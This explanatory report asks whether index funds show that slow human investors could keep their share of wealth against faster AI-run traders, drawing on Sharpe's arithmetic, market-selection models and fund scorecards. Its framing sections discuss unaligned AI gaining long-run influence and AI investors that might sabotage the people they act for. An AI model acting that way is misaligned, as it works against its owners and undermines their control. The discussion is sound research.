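# Index Funds as Evidence That Slow Investors Could Keep Their Share of Wealth in an AI-Run Economy

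## What is the claim, and why look to index funds for evidence?

An index fund holds the securities on a published list by a fixed rule, usually in proportion to their market value. Its managers make almost no judgements about which companies will do well, yet index funds have matched or beaten most professional fund managers for decades. Some people who write about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence see this as a precedent. If investors who barely think about their holdings can keep pace with full-time professionals, they argue, then humans might keep their share of wealth in an economy run by much faster and more capable AI systems.

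### Shares, indexes and passive holding

A share is a part of the ownership of a company. Every share of the same class carries the same claim on whatever the company pays out (a pro-rata claim), and most shares carry a vote. A company's market value is the price of one share times the number of shares. A stock index is a list of companies with a rule that gives each a weight. The best known is the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies. In a market-value-weighted index, a company's weight is its market value divided by the total market value of all the companies on the list.

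Suppose a market has three firms, worth 600, 300 and 100. A fund with 10 to invest puts 6, 3 and 1 into them, so it owns 1% of each. If the first firm doubles in value, the market is worth 1,600 and the fund's holdings are worth 16. The fund still owns 1% of the market without having traded, and nobody at the fund had to foresee the doubling. This works because the fund invests in each firm in proportion to its market value. A fund that kept equal sums in each firm would have to sell some of its shares in the first to make its holdings equal again.

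This report uses the economist William Sharpe's definitions of "passive" and "active". A passive investor owns every security in a market in proportion to its market value, and an active investor is anyone whose holdings differ from those proportions, skilled or not. Passive investors still have to trade occasionally to stay in proportion, because companies issue new shares and new companies join the market. Someone who bought shares in 1980 and forgot about them is inactive rather than passive. An S&P 500 fund is passive only with respect to the companies in its index. Relative to the whole market, which includes thousands of smaller firms, it is mildly active.

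Index investing was once uncommon. Morningstar's *Index Funds Have Officially Won* describes a mid-1990s forecast, very bold for its time, that indexing might someday account for 30% of the fund industry's assets. Index funds passed that level in 2015, and their share kept growing.

Passive holders can still lose money. Tsekova and Hajric (2025), in *Quant who said passive era is 'worse than Marxism' doubles down*, report on a research note by Inigo Fraser Jenkins. In it, a fictional character warns that so much money is now in funds weighted by market value, which are heavily exposed to the largest companies, that a disappointment at those companies could destroy a great deal of wealth. But the claim about AI concerns fractions, and a holder's fraction of the market is at much less risk than the amount they hold, because everyone else who owns those companies would lose too.

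### The strategy-stealing assumption

The AI half of the claim comes from a debate about unaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers and users did not intend. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a world in which humans control 99% of resources and unaligned AI controls 1%, and asked whether the humans can expect to end up with 99% of the influence over the long-run future.

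Humans can keep their share if they can copy what the AI does. If the human 99% is split into 99 groups, each has as much as the AI. If every group can do as well as the AI by imitating it, the AI has no edge over any of them and should expect to end up with about 1%. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, humans with similar resources have a counterpart that wins them a similar amount of *flexible* influence. ("Stealing" here means imitation.) Flexible influence is control over resources whose owner can decide later how to use them. Humans need this flexibility because they have not settled what they want, whereas an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, the field's stock example, can commit to paperclips today.

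In the comments under the essay, Wei Dai, one of its most persistent critics, suggested that the assumption works better as a goal, something people should try to make true. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments, and agreed that the goal deserved a better name of its own. Index funds are relevant to both readings, since they might be a case where the copying already works, or at least a hint about how to arrange it.

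People who deliberate slowly could lose their share of wealth, because working out what they want may take decades of argument, perhaps generations, and in the meantime others build factories and buy land. If the deliberators have to compete in person, they must either cut their thinking short or fall behind. By the time two slow parties agree on how to treat each other, a faster third party may own most of what they were discussing. The usual answer is to have AI systems compete on people's behalf while the people go on thinking. The instruction Christiano had in mind was roughly to make money and then make sure the human stays in control of it. Wei Dai doubted that this would be enough, partly because people may fail to understand a subtle strategy and so be unable to copy it. Christiano himself thought the most important way the assumption could fail was that humans might be able to build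 smart AI but not aligned AI, which would leave them without a delegate they could trust.

That last worry is the best reason to look at index funds. An index fund is also a delegate that lets its owner stop thinking about investment, but it needs only a list of investments and a rule for holding them, while Christiano's version needs a trustworthy machine as clever as its rivals. If an index fund protects its owner's share of wealth against much better investors, then at least one part of the competition might not depend on solving alignment first.

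### Christiano's model of capital accumulation

Christiano gives a reason to care about a fixed fraction even if AI makes the whole economy far larger. Part of his argument appears in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, where he says that AI probably makes humans richer in absolute terms, but that people also care about their fraction of influence over the future. He had treated the question more fully in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano 2014), five years before the strategy-stealing essay. It begins with a model that he calls naïve and "empirically untenable".

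In the model, the world's resources at one date produce most of its resources at the next, and whoever controls resources controls what they produce. Suppose one holder has *w* out of the world's total *W*. If everyone reinvests everything and all resources grow by a factor *g*, the holder then has *gw* out of *gW*, so the holder's share is still *w/W*. Holders who consume some of their resources lose share to those who don't, until the most patient own nearly everything and the shares stabilize. On this model, a holder who gains 1% of the world's resources could keep that share for a very long time. Christiano treats the holders as sets of values rather than people, and a set of values controls whatever resources serve it.

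History looks nothing like this. The distribution of wealth a thousand years ago has had a small effect on the present world, or at any rate an unpredictable one. Christiano's explanation is that the most important resources are people, and owning a lot of the world today does not give anyone control over the people of tomorrow. He spells this out in four ways:

1. Children do not reliably inherit their parents' values, so 1% of this generation sharing a view does not mean that 1% of the next will.
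2. Somebody with 1% of the capital collects only about 0.3% of gross world product, because most of the product goes out as wages.
3. Governments tax large fortunes, or confiscate them.
4. Owners die, and the managers who take over never have quite the same aims.

The wage point is the easiest to illustrate with numbers, though the ones here are invented. Suppose the world's capital is 1,000 and its yearly product is 100, with 30 going to owners and 70 to workers, and everyone saves everything. A holder with 10 receives 0.3 and ends the year with 10.3 out of 1,100, or about 0.94%. After ten years at these rates, the original 1% has fallen to about 0.52%. The holder spent nothing and made no mistakes, but their share shrank because workers saved their wages and became owners too.

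The holder also can't easily fix this by buying the labour. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do) observes that money is surprisingly ineffective for buying top talent. Its example is the rocket company Blue Origin, which started two years before its rival SpaceX and was much better funded for most of its history, but still did not win.

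Christiano suggests that machine intelligence could make the naïve model true. Once cheap AI pushes human wages below what a person can live on, labour becomes another form of capital. A holder with 1% of the resources owns about 1% of the machine workers and collects 1% of their earnings. In the example above, the holder now receives 1 instead of 0.3 and ends the year with 11 out of 1,100, which is still 1%. The other three leaks may close as well. Owners could, "probably, eventually", set the values of the machines they build, and one machine manager, or copies of it, could serve the same aims indefinitely. His point about taxes is the most speculative of the four. If machines win political representation, and 1% of them share the holder's values, there is no particular reason for those values to lose ground in politics.

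One step in the essay closely resembles indexing. Suppose owners fail to capture everything their resources produce, and the rest goes to lucky strangers. Christiano replies that a lucky stranger is then just another kind of capital, so an owner with *x*% of the resources can own *x*% of the lucky strangers too. This is the logic of the three-firm fund applied to the whole economy. It works only if everything that might turn out lucky is for sale to everyone early enough.

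He called the conclusion plausible but "very far from certain", and it is mixed news for humans. If the arrival of machine intelligence freezes the distribution of influence, any losses people suffer during the transition also become permanent, including losses to machines with alien values.

Two later works start from something like Christiano's premise and work out its implications, so neither is evidence that the premise is true. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, reconsiders the economist Thomas Piketty's account of inequality in light of advanced AI, and expects wealth to collect among those who save most and invest with the longest view. This depends on capital and labour being "gross substitutes", which roughly means that more capital raises the share of income that goes to its owners. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) puts a version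 of Christiano's point about wages into a growth model. Households in the model expect AI labour to go to people in proportion to their wealth, so they compete to be wealthy beforehand. This competition raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, from about 3% without it.

### The argument in premises

With those pieces in hand, the index-fund argument looks like this:

1. A passive holder earns the market return without matching the skill of other investors.
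2. The record of index funds confirms it.
3. AI-run firms, meaning companies where AI systems make most of the business decisions, will have shares that people can hold in the same way.
4. So owners who decide slowly can keep their share.

None of the works named here makes the whole argument, which is pieced together from them. *Keeping capital is the challenge* comes closest to the first three premises. It points out that ordinary investors already trade against firms that count a shop's customers from satellite photographs, and still do well by diversifying and holding their investments. It argues that more powerful AI only strengthens the case for buying and holding. But the essay is about having enough to live on once wages are gone, which is a weaker condition than keeping a constant share of wealth, and the main risk it discusses is that people may no longer be able to prove what they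 own.

The conclusion is closer to Tom Davidson's position in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to a paper arguing that humans could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. He argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, so the human share of wealth stays constant. He expects that wealth to be very concentrated among a few people. Instead of index funds, he relies on superhuman AI to invest for people, provided it does not sabotage them.

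*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) rejects the argument that humans need not understand the new economy if they can own a slice of all of it through indexing. Beren argues that nobody can really index an economy in the middle of a technological revolution, when most of the growth happens in new firms that outsiders struggle to buy into.

Premise 3 already has a real-world parallel. In June 2026, Fortune's coverage of index funds included a headline about SpaceX reaching workers' retirement accounts whether they cared about it or not, and another about a possible change to S&P Dow Jones's listing rules that would benefit SpaceX and Anthropic. Neither company is AI-run in the sense above, but the premise depends on details such as when and how such firms enter the indexes.

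Each premise could fail while the others stand, so the following sections test them in turn, beginning with Sharpe's proof of the first.

### Three things "share" can mean

The meaning of "share" shifts in this argument, even leaving aside its use for a unit of stock. It can mean a fraction of the listed market, which is the total value of all publicly traded securities. A passive holder keeps this fraction in the three-firm example, and premises 1 and 2 concern only this meaning.

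It may also refer to a fraction of all capital, including private firms. Suppose the listed market is worth 100 and private firms are worth 50, and a holder owns 1% of the listed market and no private firms. The holder has 0.67% of all capital. If private firms grow to 200 while the listed market stays at 100, that share falls to 0.33%, but an index fund's annual report would not show the fall. Christiano's 2014 model requires the share of all capital to hold steady, so the argument depends on premise 3 to get from the listed market to all capital.

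Or it may refer to influence, which is what the strategy-stealing assumption was originally about. Somebody could own 1% of every firm on Earth and have no say in what any of them does. Beren thinks humans are likely to lose their say even before they lose ownership, because managers know far more about a company than its scattered shareholders do, and AI managers would widen that gap.

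## Why does a passive holder earn the market return however skilled the others are?

The first premise follows from the definition of a passive holder, so checking it requires no market data. Sharpe published the proof in 1991 as *The Arithmetic of Active Management*. On his list of *Online Articles and Papers*, he describes it as a more serious treatment of the subject than his 1976 article, *The Parable of the Money Managers*. He was answering investment professionals who kept claiming, for example, that any graduate of their business school should be able to beat an index fund over a market cycle.

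### Sharpe's proof

Over any period, such as a year, everyone who owns securities in a market such as the S&P 500 is either a passive or an active investor, so the two groups together own the whole market.

The market's return is the average of the returns on its securities, weighted by their values at the start of the year. A passive holder has the same securities in the same proportions, so before costs they earn that average. Active investors own the rest of the market, so if the whole market and the passive part both returned 10%, the active part must have returned 10% too.

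In symbols, suppose passive holders own a fraction *m* of the market, the market returns *R*, and the average actively managed dollar returns *A*. Then

*R* = *m* × *R* + (1 − *m*) × *A*

As long as there are any active investors, this holds only if *A* = *R*. So Sharpe's first conclusion is that, before costs, the average active dollar earns the same as the average passive dollar.

His second conclusion is that after costs the average active dollar earns less than the average passive dollar, because active managers spend more on research and trading. Advisor Perspectives' *Sharpe's Arithmetic and the Risk Matters Hypothesis* (2024) estimates that active funds investing in US shares charge, on average, roughly 0.6 percentage points a year more than index funds. It argues that investors should worry at least as much about the extra risk of concentrated portfolios.

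The proof doesn't depend on how skilled anyone is. Skill determines how the active investors divide their return among themselves. As Pedersen writes in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, "one active investor's gain is another active investor's loss".

### Adding AI-run traders

Suppose a market is worth 1,000. Passive holders own 300 of it, AI-run traders own 200, and other active investors own 500. Over a year the market returns 10% and grows to 1,100. The passive holders earn the same 10% and end with 330, while the AI-run traders earn 16% and end with 232. That leaves 538 for the other active investors, who started with 500 and so earned 7.6%.

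The passive holders still own 30% of the market. The AI-run traders have gone from 20% to 21.1%, and the other active investors from 50% to 48.9%. If the AI-run traders had earned 40% instead, they would have 280 and the others would have 490, a 2% loss, but the passive holders would still have 330. Even if the AI-run traders had taken everything the other active investors owned and ended up with 770, the passive holders would still have 330.

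The AI-run traders can't earn 16% forever. Suppose the market keeps returning 10%. After ten years the AI-run traders own 34% of the market, and they can earn 16% the next year only if the other active investors earn 4.3%. After twenty years they own 58% and the other active investors own 12%, so the others would have to lose 18.6% the next year. In the twenty-fourth year 16% becomes impossible, because the others have too little left to lose. Once the AI-run traders own all the active money, their average return before costs is the market return. In practice, the losers would probably switch to index funds well before then, which would end the AI-run traders' advantage sooner.

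The 0.6% fee gap makes little difference to whether a passive holder keeps a constant share of wealth. If AI made research and trading almost free, the gap would close, but the passive holder would still match the average return on actively managed money, which is enough.

A commentary from the CFA Institute objects that Sharpe ignores what active managers' spending achieves for the market as a whole, and compares his argument to judging research and development in a world with nothing left to invent. That spending could well affect the market return. But if it raises the return, passive holders receive the same percentage gain as the average active investor, so the objection doesn't affect their share.

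### The proof over many rounds

Sharpe's proof covers one period, after the fact. A model that Lawrence Blume and David Easley published in 1992 shows what happens when traders with different beliefs face uncertain outcomes repeatedly. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) uses the same market structure, and *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets* (Blume, 2011) goes through the algebra.

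The model works much like a betting pool at a racetrack. In each round one of several outcomes will happen, and for each outcome there is a security that pays only if that outcome occurs. Traders put all their wealth into these securities. Count the total wealth as 1, and take a trader with share *w* who puts a fraction *a(s)* of it on outcome *s*. The price *q(s)* is the total that everyone has put on *s*. If *s* happens, the people who bet on it divide the whole pool in proportion to their bets, so the trader's new share is

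*w* × *a(s)* / *q(s)*

A trader's share of wealth grows if the fraction they put on the winning outcome is higher than its price, and shrinks if it is lower. A passive holder copies the prices, so *a(s)* = *q(s)* for every outcome and their share stays at *w*. This holds in every round, whichever outcome happens, so it doesn't depend on luck evening out over time.

Now suppose there are two outcomes, A and B, with true odds of 70/30. As before, the passive holder has 30% of the wealth. An informed trader with 20% knows the odds and bets 70/30. A misinformed trader with 50% thinks the outcome is a coin toss and bets 50/50. The passive holder's money follows the price and doesn't move it, so the price of A is the average of the two active traders' bets on A, weighted by wealth, which is (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.7, or about 0.557.

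If A happens in the first round, the informed trader's share rises to 25.1% and the misinformed trader's falls to 44.9%. If B happens, the informed trader's share falls to 13.5% and the misinformed trader's rises to 56.5%. So the informed trader loses share in about three rounds out of ten, and the advantage of better forecasting appears over longer runs. The table gives the shares if A happens in exactly 70% of rounds.

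| Rounds played | Passive | Informed | Misinformed | Price of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.557 |
| 10 | 30% | 33.4% | 36.6% | 0.595 |
| 50 | 30% | 67.3% | 2.7% | 0.692 |
| 100 | 30% | 69.95% | 0.05% | 0.700 |

The informed trader's wealth relative to the misinformed trader's goes up by a factor of 1.4 when A happens and down by a factor of 0.6 when B happens, which works out at growth of about 8.6% a round. The general measure of how badly a fixed bet *a* does is its relative entropy, where *p(s)* is the true probability of each outcome:

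*I(a)* = sum over outcomes of *p(s)* × log( *p(s)* / *a(s)* )

Relative entropy is zero for the informed trader and about 0.082 for the misinformed one. Among traders who never change their bets, the one with the lowest relative entropy ends up with everything the group owns. This result doesn't apply to the passive holder, whose bet changes with the prices. That bet starts at 55.7/44.3 and finishes at 70/30, though the passive holder has never formed an opinion about the odds. By then prices match the informed trader's 70/30 bet, so the informed trader has become a passive holder too.

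Blume and Easley (2008) point out in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* that prices in a market like this move exactly as a Bayesian's forecasts would. A Bayesian here is someone who gives each of several theories a probability and shifts those probabilities as evidence comes in. In the example, the Bayesian's starting probabilities are the two active traders' shares of the active money, 2/7 for the 70/30 theory and 5/7 for the coin toss. The passive holder gets the Bayesian's forecast just by reading the prices.

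The passive holder is still protected when there are more than two outcomes and when one round affects the next. *Market Selection and Survival of Investment Strategies* (Amir, Evstigneev and colleagues, 2002) studies a market where the current state affects the odds of the next one and where traders may be unable to bet on every outcome separately. It finds that a trader who divides wealth among assets according to their expected payoffs eventually owns the whole market, provided this strategy remains distinct from holding the market portfolio. A trader who holds the market portfolio keeps a constant fraction of the wealth, and so can neither take over the market nor be driven out.

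*The evolution of portfolio rules and the capital asset pricing model* seems to contradict this. The capital asset pricing model (CAPM) is a theory of how markets price risk, and its usual advice is to hold the market portfolio. In that paper, the share of wealth held by traders who follow the CAPM as a rule of thumb can shrink to zero once a trader who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth enters the market. This is probably because the CAPM also lets investors split their money between the market portfolio and a safe asset. An investor who does that no longer holds everything in market proportions, so is active in Sharpe's sense.

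### Which active traders survive?

In these models, an investor with mildly wrong opinions can lose everything over enough rounds, whereas in Sharpe's single year the same investor does only a little worse than average.

Accurate forecasts aren't enough to prevent this. According to the summary of the 1992 result in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000), if everyone saves by the same rule, traders who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with all the wealth, but if nobody does this, the winners need not be the best forecasters. Suppose a trader knows the odds are 70/30 but greedily puts 95% on A every round. The ratio of the greedy trader's wealth to the coin-toss trader's is multiplied by 1.9 whenever A happens and divided by 10 whenever B happens. After seven As and three Bs, that ratio is about 9% of what it was. An AI system that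 forecasts better than everyone else could lose its share in the same way if it bet too boldly.

Sandroni also studied traders who choose both how much to save and how to invest. He found that if all of them are equally patient and some forecast correctly, everyone who survives forecasts correctly. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended this to a broad class of economies with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible outcome. In these economies, only patience and beliefs determine who survives, not attitudes to risk. The result can fail when markets are incomplete. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a case in which overoptimistic traders push asset prices so high that rational traders prefer to spend their money now, and so vanish. It also cites a model in which informed traders have to pay for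 their information and uninformed traders survive.

Easley and colleagues study traders who learn as they go. They measure a trader's regret, which is how far the growth of the trader's wealth (in logarithms) falls short of what the best fixed bet would have achieved with hindsight. Computer scientists usually count a learning method as successful if its average regret per round goes to zero, but Easley and colleagues prove that survival requires more. A trader survives only if their total regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. A trader whose regret grows as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds still loses their entire share to a Bayesian who started with a finite list of theories that included the true one. The Bayesian loses their entire share instead if the true theory isn't on the list, or if they make tiny random errors in updating.

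The passive holder passes this test automatically. Someone who always has 30% can't fall further and further behind a competitor who can never own more than the other 70%. This is quite a strong argument for indexing for slow owners considering having an AI system trade for them. In these models, owners who choose the second-best learner can eventually lose everything, while those who copy the prices keep their share.

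"Eventually" may be a long time, though. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) describes a market where traders die and new ones replace them. The most accurate traders die before they have time to profit from their accuracy, so prices mostly reflect the beliefs of people who got rich by being right in the past. AI traders don't have to die, so the 1992 model may fit a market full of them better than it has fit markets so far.

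### What does the proof assume?

Sharpe assumes that passive holders bought their securities before the period began and don't sell until it ends. He notes that when they do trade, they may have to trade with active managers, who charge for their willingness to buy or sell.

The betting model also has to assume that the passive holder knows current prices, because its securities last only one round and the holder must buy new ones every time. Suppose A happens in the first round, and in the second the passive holder copies the first round's prices by mistake. The holder is now slightly misinformed, so their share falls on average from 30% to about 29.8%. Owners of ordinary shares avoid this problem as long as they aren't trading, because their holdings stay in proportion however slowly they react, as in the three-firm example.

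The set of securities also has to stay fixed. Sharpe says in a footnote that mergers, new listings and reinvested dividends complicate the calculation without affecting the principle, but Pedersen points out that passive holders must trade to stay passive as the market changes. Everyone also has to save at the same rate. In the three-group example, nobody added or withdrew money. Blume's version of the model includes saving, and in it the wealth share of a trader who saves less than the others can shrink toward zero even if the trader forecasts just as well.

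### Averages, medians and individual managers

Sharpe's conclusions are about the average actively managed dollar, not the average manager. Suppose three funds manage the 700 of active money in the example. The largest has 500 and earns 8%, and the other two have 100 each and earn 15%. Together they gain 40 + 15 + 15 = 70, which is 10% of 700, as the proof requires. But two of the three managers, including the median one, beat the market.

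The proof also allows a particular manager to beat the market every year. Sharpe acknowledges this, but adds that managers who beat it after costs must hold a minority of the active money. That limit doesn't follow from his arithmetic. After twenty years in the example above, the AI-run traders hold more than four fifths of the active money, and they can still earn 16% that year if the rest of the active money loses 18.6%. They would be well ahead of the index even with the 0.6% fee gap.

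For the same reason, a group of funds can beat or trail an index without contradicting Sharpe. A simple average across funds counts a small fund as heavily as a large one, and managers of small funds tend to favour small companies, so they look skilful in years when small companies do well. Many active funds hold some cash, which helps them when the market falls and hurts them when it rises. Researchers who leave out closed funds omit many of the worst results. All professional managers together could even beat the index after costs if amateur investors lost enough to them.

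## How have index funds done against active managers?

Sharpe's proof leaves open whether professional managers as a group beat the market at the expense of amateurs, so answering that question requires data. Ganti (2026), in *Measuring the Managers*, traces the search for that data back to the economist Alfred Cowles, who concluded in 1933 that the best forecasting records of his day were probably luck. Most of the figures people quote today come from two regular scorecards, SPIVA (S&P Indices Versus Active) from S&P Dow Jones Indices and the Active/Passive Barometer from the research firm Morningstar.

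### How the scorecards work

For SPIVA, S&P lists every active fund on sale at the start of a period and matches each to an index for its category, such as the S&P 500 for funds that buy large US companies. At the end, it counts the funds that survived and beat their index. Every other fund counts as an underperformer, including those that closed or merged into another fund, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA By the Numbers*.

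Counting closed funds as failures avoids survivorship bias. Suppose 100 funds start, 40 close after bad results, and 30 of the remaining 60 beat the index. Half the survivors succeeded, but an investor who picked a fund at random at the start had only a 30% chance of success. The drawback is that a fund that was beating the index when its owner merged it into another also counts as a failure. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues report in *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* that 10% of the US stock funds ranked in the top quarter over the five years to 2020 had closed or merged five years later, compared with 23% of those in the bottom quarter.

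Counting closed accounts as failures can greatly raise the reported failure rate. *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard* (Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty) covers accounts that managers run for pension funds and other institutions. Over the ten years to 2025, 58% of the accounts investing in small US companies failed the SPIVA test before fees, yet the average account returned 10.8% a year and the index returned 9.8%. Closures explain most of this apparent contradiction. About 37% of the accounts closed, and roughly two thirds of the survivors beat the index.

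S&P has a commercial interest in the result because it earns licence fees from funds that track its indices. Morningstar licenses indices too. This is a reason to check S&P's method, which is public, but academic studies with no such interest also find that most active funds trail after fees.

Morningstar treats closed funds the same way but compares active funds with the average result of actual index funds in the same category, after fees, because nobody can buy an index directly. This can be a much easier target. Over the ten years to 2025, only 12% of active emerging-market funds survived and beat S&P's index. *US Active/Passive Barometer* (Armour, Gorbatikov and Kowara, 2026) finds that 29% survived and beat the average index fund. The two firms also use different categories and indices, so fees explain only part of that gap. Morningstar's comparison is better for slow investors because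 they would have to buy a real fund.

Index funds also close. Among funds that invest in large US companies and were on sale at the end of 2005, 59% of index funds and 37% of active funds survived to the end of 2025. So even an index investor may occasionally have to pick a new fund.

### The latest results

In 2025, 79% of active funds investing in large US companies trailed the S&P 500, the fourth-worst result for these managers in 25 years. In the first half of 2026, 67% did, according to Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026), *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026*. The only years in which most of these funds beat the index were 2005, 2007 and 2009, according to the yearly figures in Ganti, Di Gioia and Didio (2025), *SPIVA U.S. Scorecard*.

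Active funds do worse over longer periods, as fees add up and more funds close. Swedroe reports in *Active Management's Persistent Failure* that 95% of active US stock funds trailed the broader S&P 1500 over the twenty years to 2025, and fewer than half survived. Over fifteen years, 95.6% of global stock funds trailed their index. On Morningstar's easier test, 4.3% of funds that hold a mixture of large US companies succeeded over fifteen years and 6.4% over twenty.

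Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026), which runs to June 2026, covers about 9,200 funds with $29 trillion in assets. Just over 40% of the active funds survived and beat their index-fund rivals over one year, and 25% did so over ten. Over ten years, a third of the active funds with the lowest fees succeeded, compared with a fifth of those with the highest.

### Where active funds did better

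The next table gives the percentage of funds that trailed their S&P index after fees. The 2025 figures come from InvestmentNews' *Active managers stumble again in 2025 as large caps dominate* (2026), and the others come from S&P's half-year and institutional scorecards. For bonds, the first two columns are averages across categories.

| Type of fund | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Ten years to 2025 |
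|---|---|---|---|
| Large US companies | 79% | 67% | 86% |
| Medium US companies | 55% | 74% | 81% |
| Small US companies | 41% | 69% | 76% |
| International shares | 63% | 49% | 90% |
| Global shares | 76% | 53% | 93% |
| Bonds | 70% | 38% | 73% |

Active funds that invest in small US companies looked skilful in 2025 and poor in the first half of 2026, probably because their managers also own some larger companies. Those larger holdings helped in 2025, when the S&P 500 beat S&P's small-company index by 12 percentage points. They hurt in the first half of 2026, when the small-company index was ahead by 14 points. Results over a year or less are therefore weak evidence of whether managers can pick good small companies.

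The same caution applies to the best results of 2026. In the first half of the year, only 38% of emerging-market funds and 35% of funds for small companies outside the US trailed their indexes. In Japan, more than seven in ten funds investing in large Japanese companies beat their index, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Japan Scorecard* (2026). But over the twenty years to 2025, 94.4% of emerging-market funds and 84.8% of the international small-company funds trailed. Even so, the average dollar in the small-company funds beat the index by 0.27 percentage points a year, which Swedroe calls the only such case in his data.

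Active managers have a stronger record in bonds. Over the ten years to 2025, only 38% of active bond mutual funds trailed before fees, though 73% did after fees. On Morningstar's test, 45% succeeded over the ten years to June 2026, the highest share of any broad group. Some of this success is a reward for risk, because active bond funds tend to lend to weaker borrowers than index funds do, which earns higher returns until the borrowers default. Managers can also misjudge that risk. Morningstar (2026) attributes their poor results in 2025 to decisions they made after the US announced broad tariffs that April.

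### Counting funds and counting dollars

In 2025, 82.5% of the funds in S&P's "large-cap core" category trailed the S&P 500. The average fund returned 14.3%, compared with 17.9% for the index. But Ganti also reports that the average dollar in those funds returned 19.7%, which was more than the index.

The second comparison is the one that matters for someone trying to keep a constant share of wealth. Over longer periods, index funds usually do better per dollar invested too, but by less than the fund counts suggest. In Morningstar's category for a mixture of large US companies, the average dollar in active funds earned 13.2% a year over the ten years to 2025, while the average dollar in index funds earned 14.5%. In the category for cheaply priced large companies ("value" shares), active funds were ahead by 0.1 percentage points.

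Academics have mostly studied returns before fees, since managers could have skill but keep all the gains from it as fees. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010), the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French treated all active US stock funds from 1984 to 2006 as one portfolio, weighted by fund size. The portfolio moved almost exactly with the market. Before the funds' own fees, its return was within 0.2 percentage points a year of the benchmark, a gap too small to distinguish from luck. After fees, it trailed by about one point a year. Sharpe's arithmetic predicts this result if mutual funds as a group neither gain from other active investors nor lose to them.

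Fama and French then looked at individual funds. They simulated thousands of histories in which no manager had any skill, and compared the spread of results with that of real funds. Before fees, the real data contained more very good and very bad funds than luck alone would produce. After fees, few managers had enough skill to cover their costs.

Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen reached a more favourable view in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015). They argue that percentages are the wrong measure of skill. Suppose a fund with $100 million beats its benchmark by 2 points before fees, which is worth $2 million a year. Investors notice and pour money in until the fund has $5 billion, and now the manager, who has run out of good ideas, beats the benchmark by only 0.1 points. That looks like a decline, but the manager is now extracting $5 million a year from the market.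 So they measure

value added = (return before fees − benchmark return) × size of fund

On this measure the average fund added about $3.2 million a year, and differences between managers lasted up to ten years. More than half of the funds subtracted value, but the average is positive because the larger funds did well. Customers gained little because, in Berk and van Binsbergen's account, managers collect the value of their skill in fees.

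The best result for active managers comes from *Asset Managers: Institutional Performance and Factor Exposures* (2021), by Joseph Gerakos, Juhani Linnainmaa and Adair Morse, which examined institutional accounts worth $18 trillion from 2000 to 2012. These accounts beat their benchmarks by 0.86 percentage points a year before fees and 0.42 after. They belonged to an industry that managed about 29% of the world's investable capital. If the industry's benchmarks add up to the world market, the other 71% must have trailed the market by about 0.35 points a year before fees, so the professionals may have gained at the expense of everyone else.

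These studies reach different results partly because they cover different investors. Fama and French's sample is US mutual funds, whose customers are mostly households, while institutions can bargain for lower fees and hire other managers. The studies also use different benchmarks. Berk and van Binsbergen compare funds, including those that buy foreign shares, with the Vanguard index funds available at the time. Gerakos and colleagues use a benchmark for each account's strategy, and they trace the gains to "factor exposures", meaning a tilt toward types of security that did well in the period. An investor could have achieved much of the same gain by following a simple rule.

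The period probably matters as well. Their period began as the dot-com bubble burst, when the most expensive large companies did badly and holding less of them raised returns. In the ten years to 2025 the opposite happened, and S&P's institutional scorecard shows the effect. The average institutional dollar in large US companies earned 13.9% a year before fees, almost 90 basis points less than the S&P 500's 14.8%, even though reporting is voluntary and managers with bad results have less reason to report.

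None of these results would have reduced a passive holder's share of the market, but they show that the usual claim that nobody can beat the market is too strong.

### Skill, persistence and size

If some managers are skilled, the same ones should keep winning. The *Persistence Scorecard* tests this by following one year's leading funds through the next few years. Of the 164 large-company funds in the top quarter in 2021, none stayed there every year through 2025. Pure chance would also predict fewer than one, since each fund would have a 1 in 256 chance of staying there four more times. The larger sample of funds in the top half is more useful. Of the 334 funds there in 2021, 15 stayed throughout, compared with about 21 expected by chance.

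In the three-year test, by contrast, 29% of the large-company funds in the top quarter in 2023 stayed there through 2025, compared with the 6% expected by chance. Ganti and colleagues attribute the poor five-year results to luck, but luck alone doesn't explain either test's results very well. Nor does it explain why almost half of the large-company funds in the worst quarter over 2020–2022 were in the best quarter over 2023–2025. A more natural explanation is that funds stick to a style, such as buying fast-growing technology companies, and that styles go in and out of favour for a few years at a time. That would produce runs of success followed by reversals whether or not the managers had skill.

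Berk and van Binsbergen's argument gives another reason to expect little persistence. If money follows success until the percentage advantage disappears, last year's skilled managers should look ordinary next year. Skill is also hard to see in such short records. Suppose a manager has a true edge of 1 point a year, and their results vary around the index with a standard deviation of 5 points. Statisticians usually want an average at least two standard errors above zero. After *T* years the standard error is 5/√*T*, so they would need

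*T* = (2 × 5 / 1)² = 100 years

of results. Swedroe's estimate that under 2% of active funds now show statistically significant outperformance is therefore compatible with a larger number having modest skill.

Luck can't plausibly explain the returns of Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund. Renaissance, founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, trades on statistical patterns that computers find in prices. According to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Medallion returned an average of about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and 39% after fees, which were among the highest in the industry.

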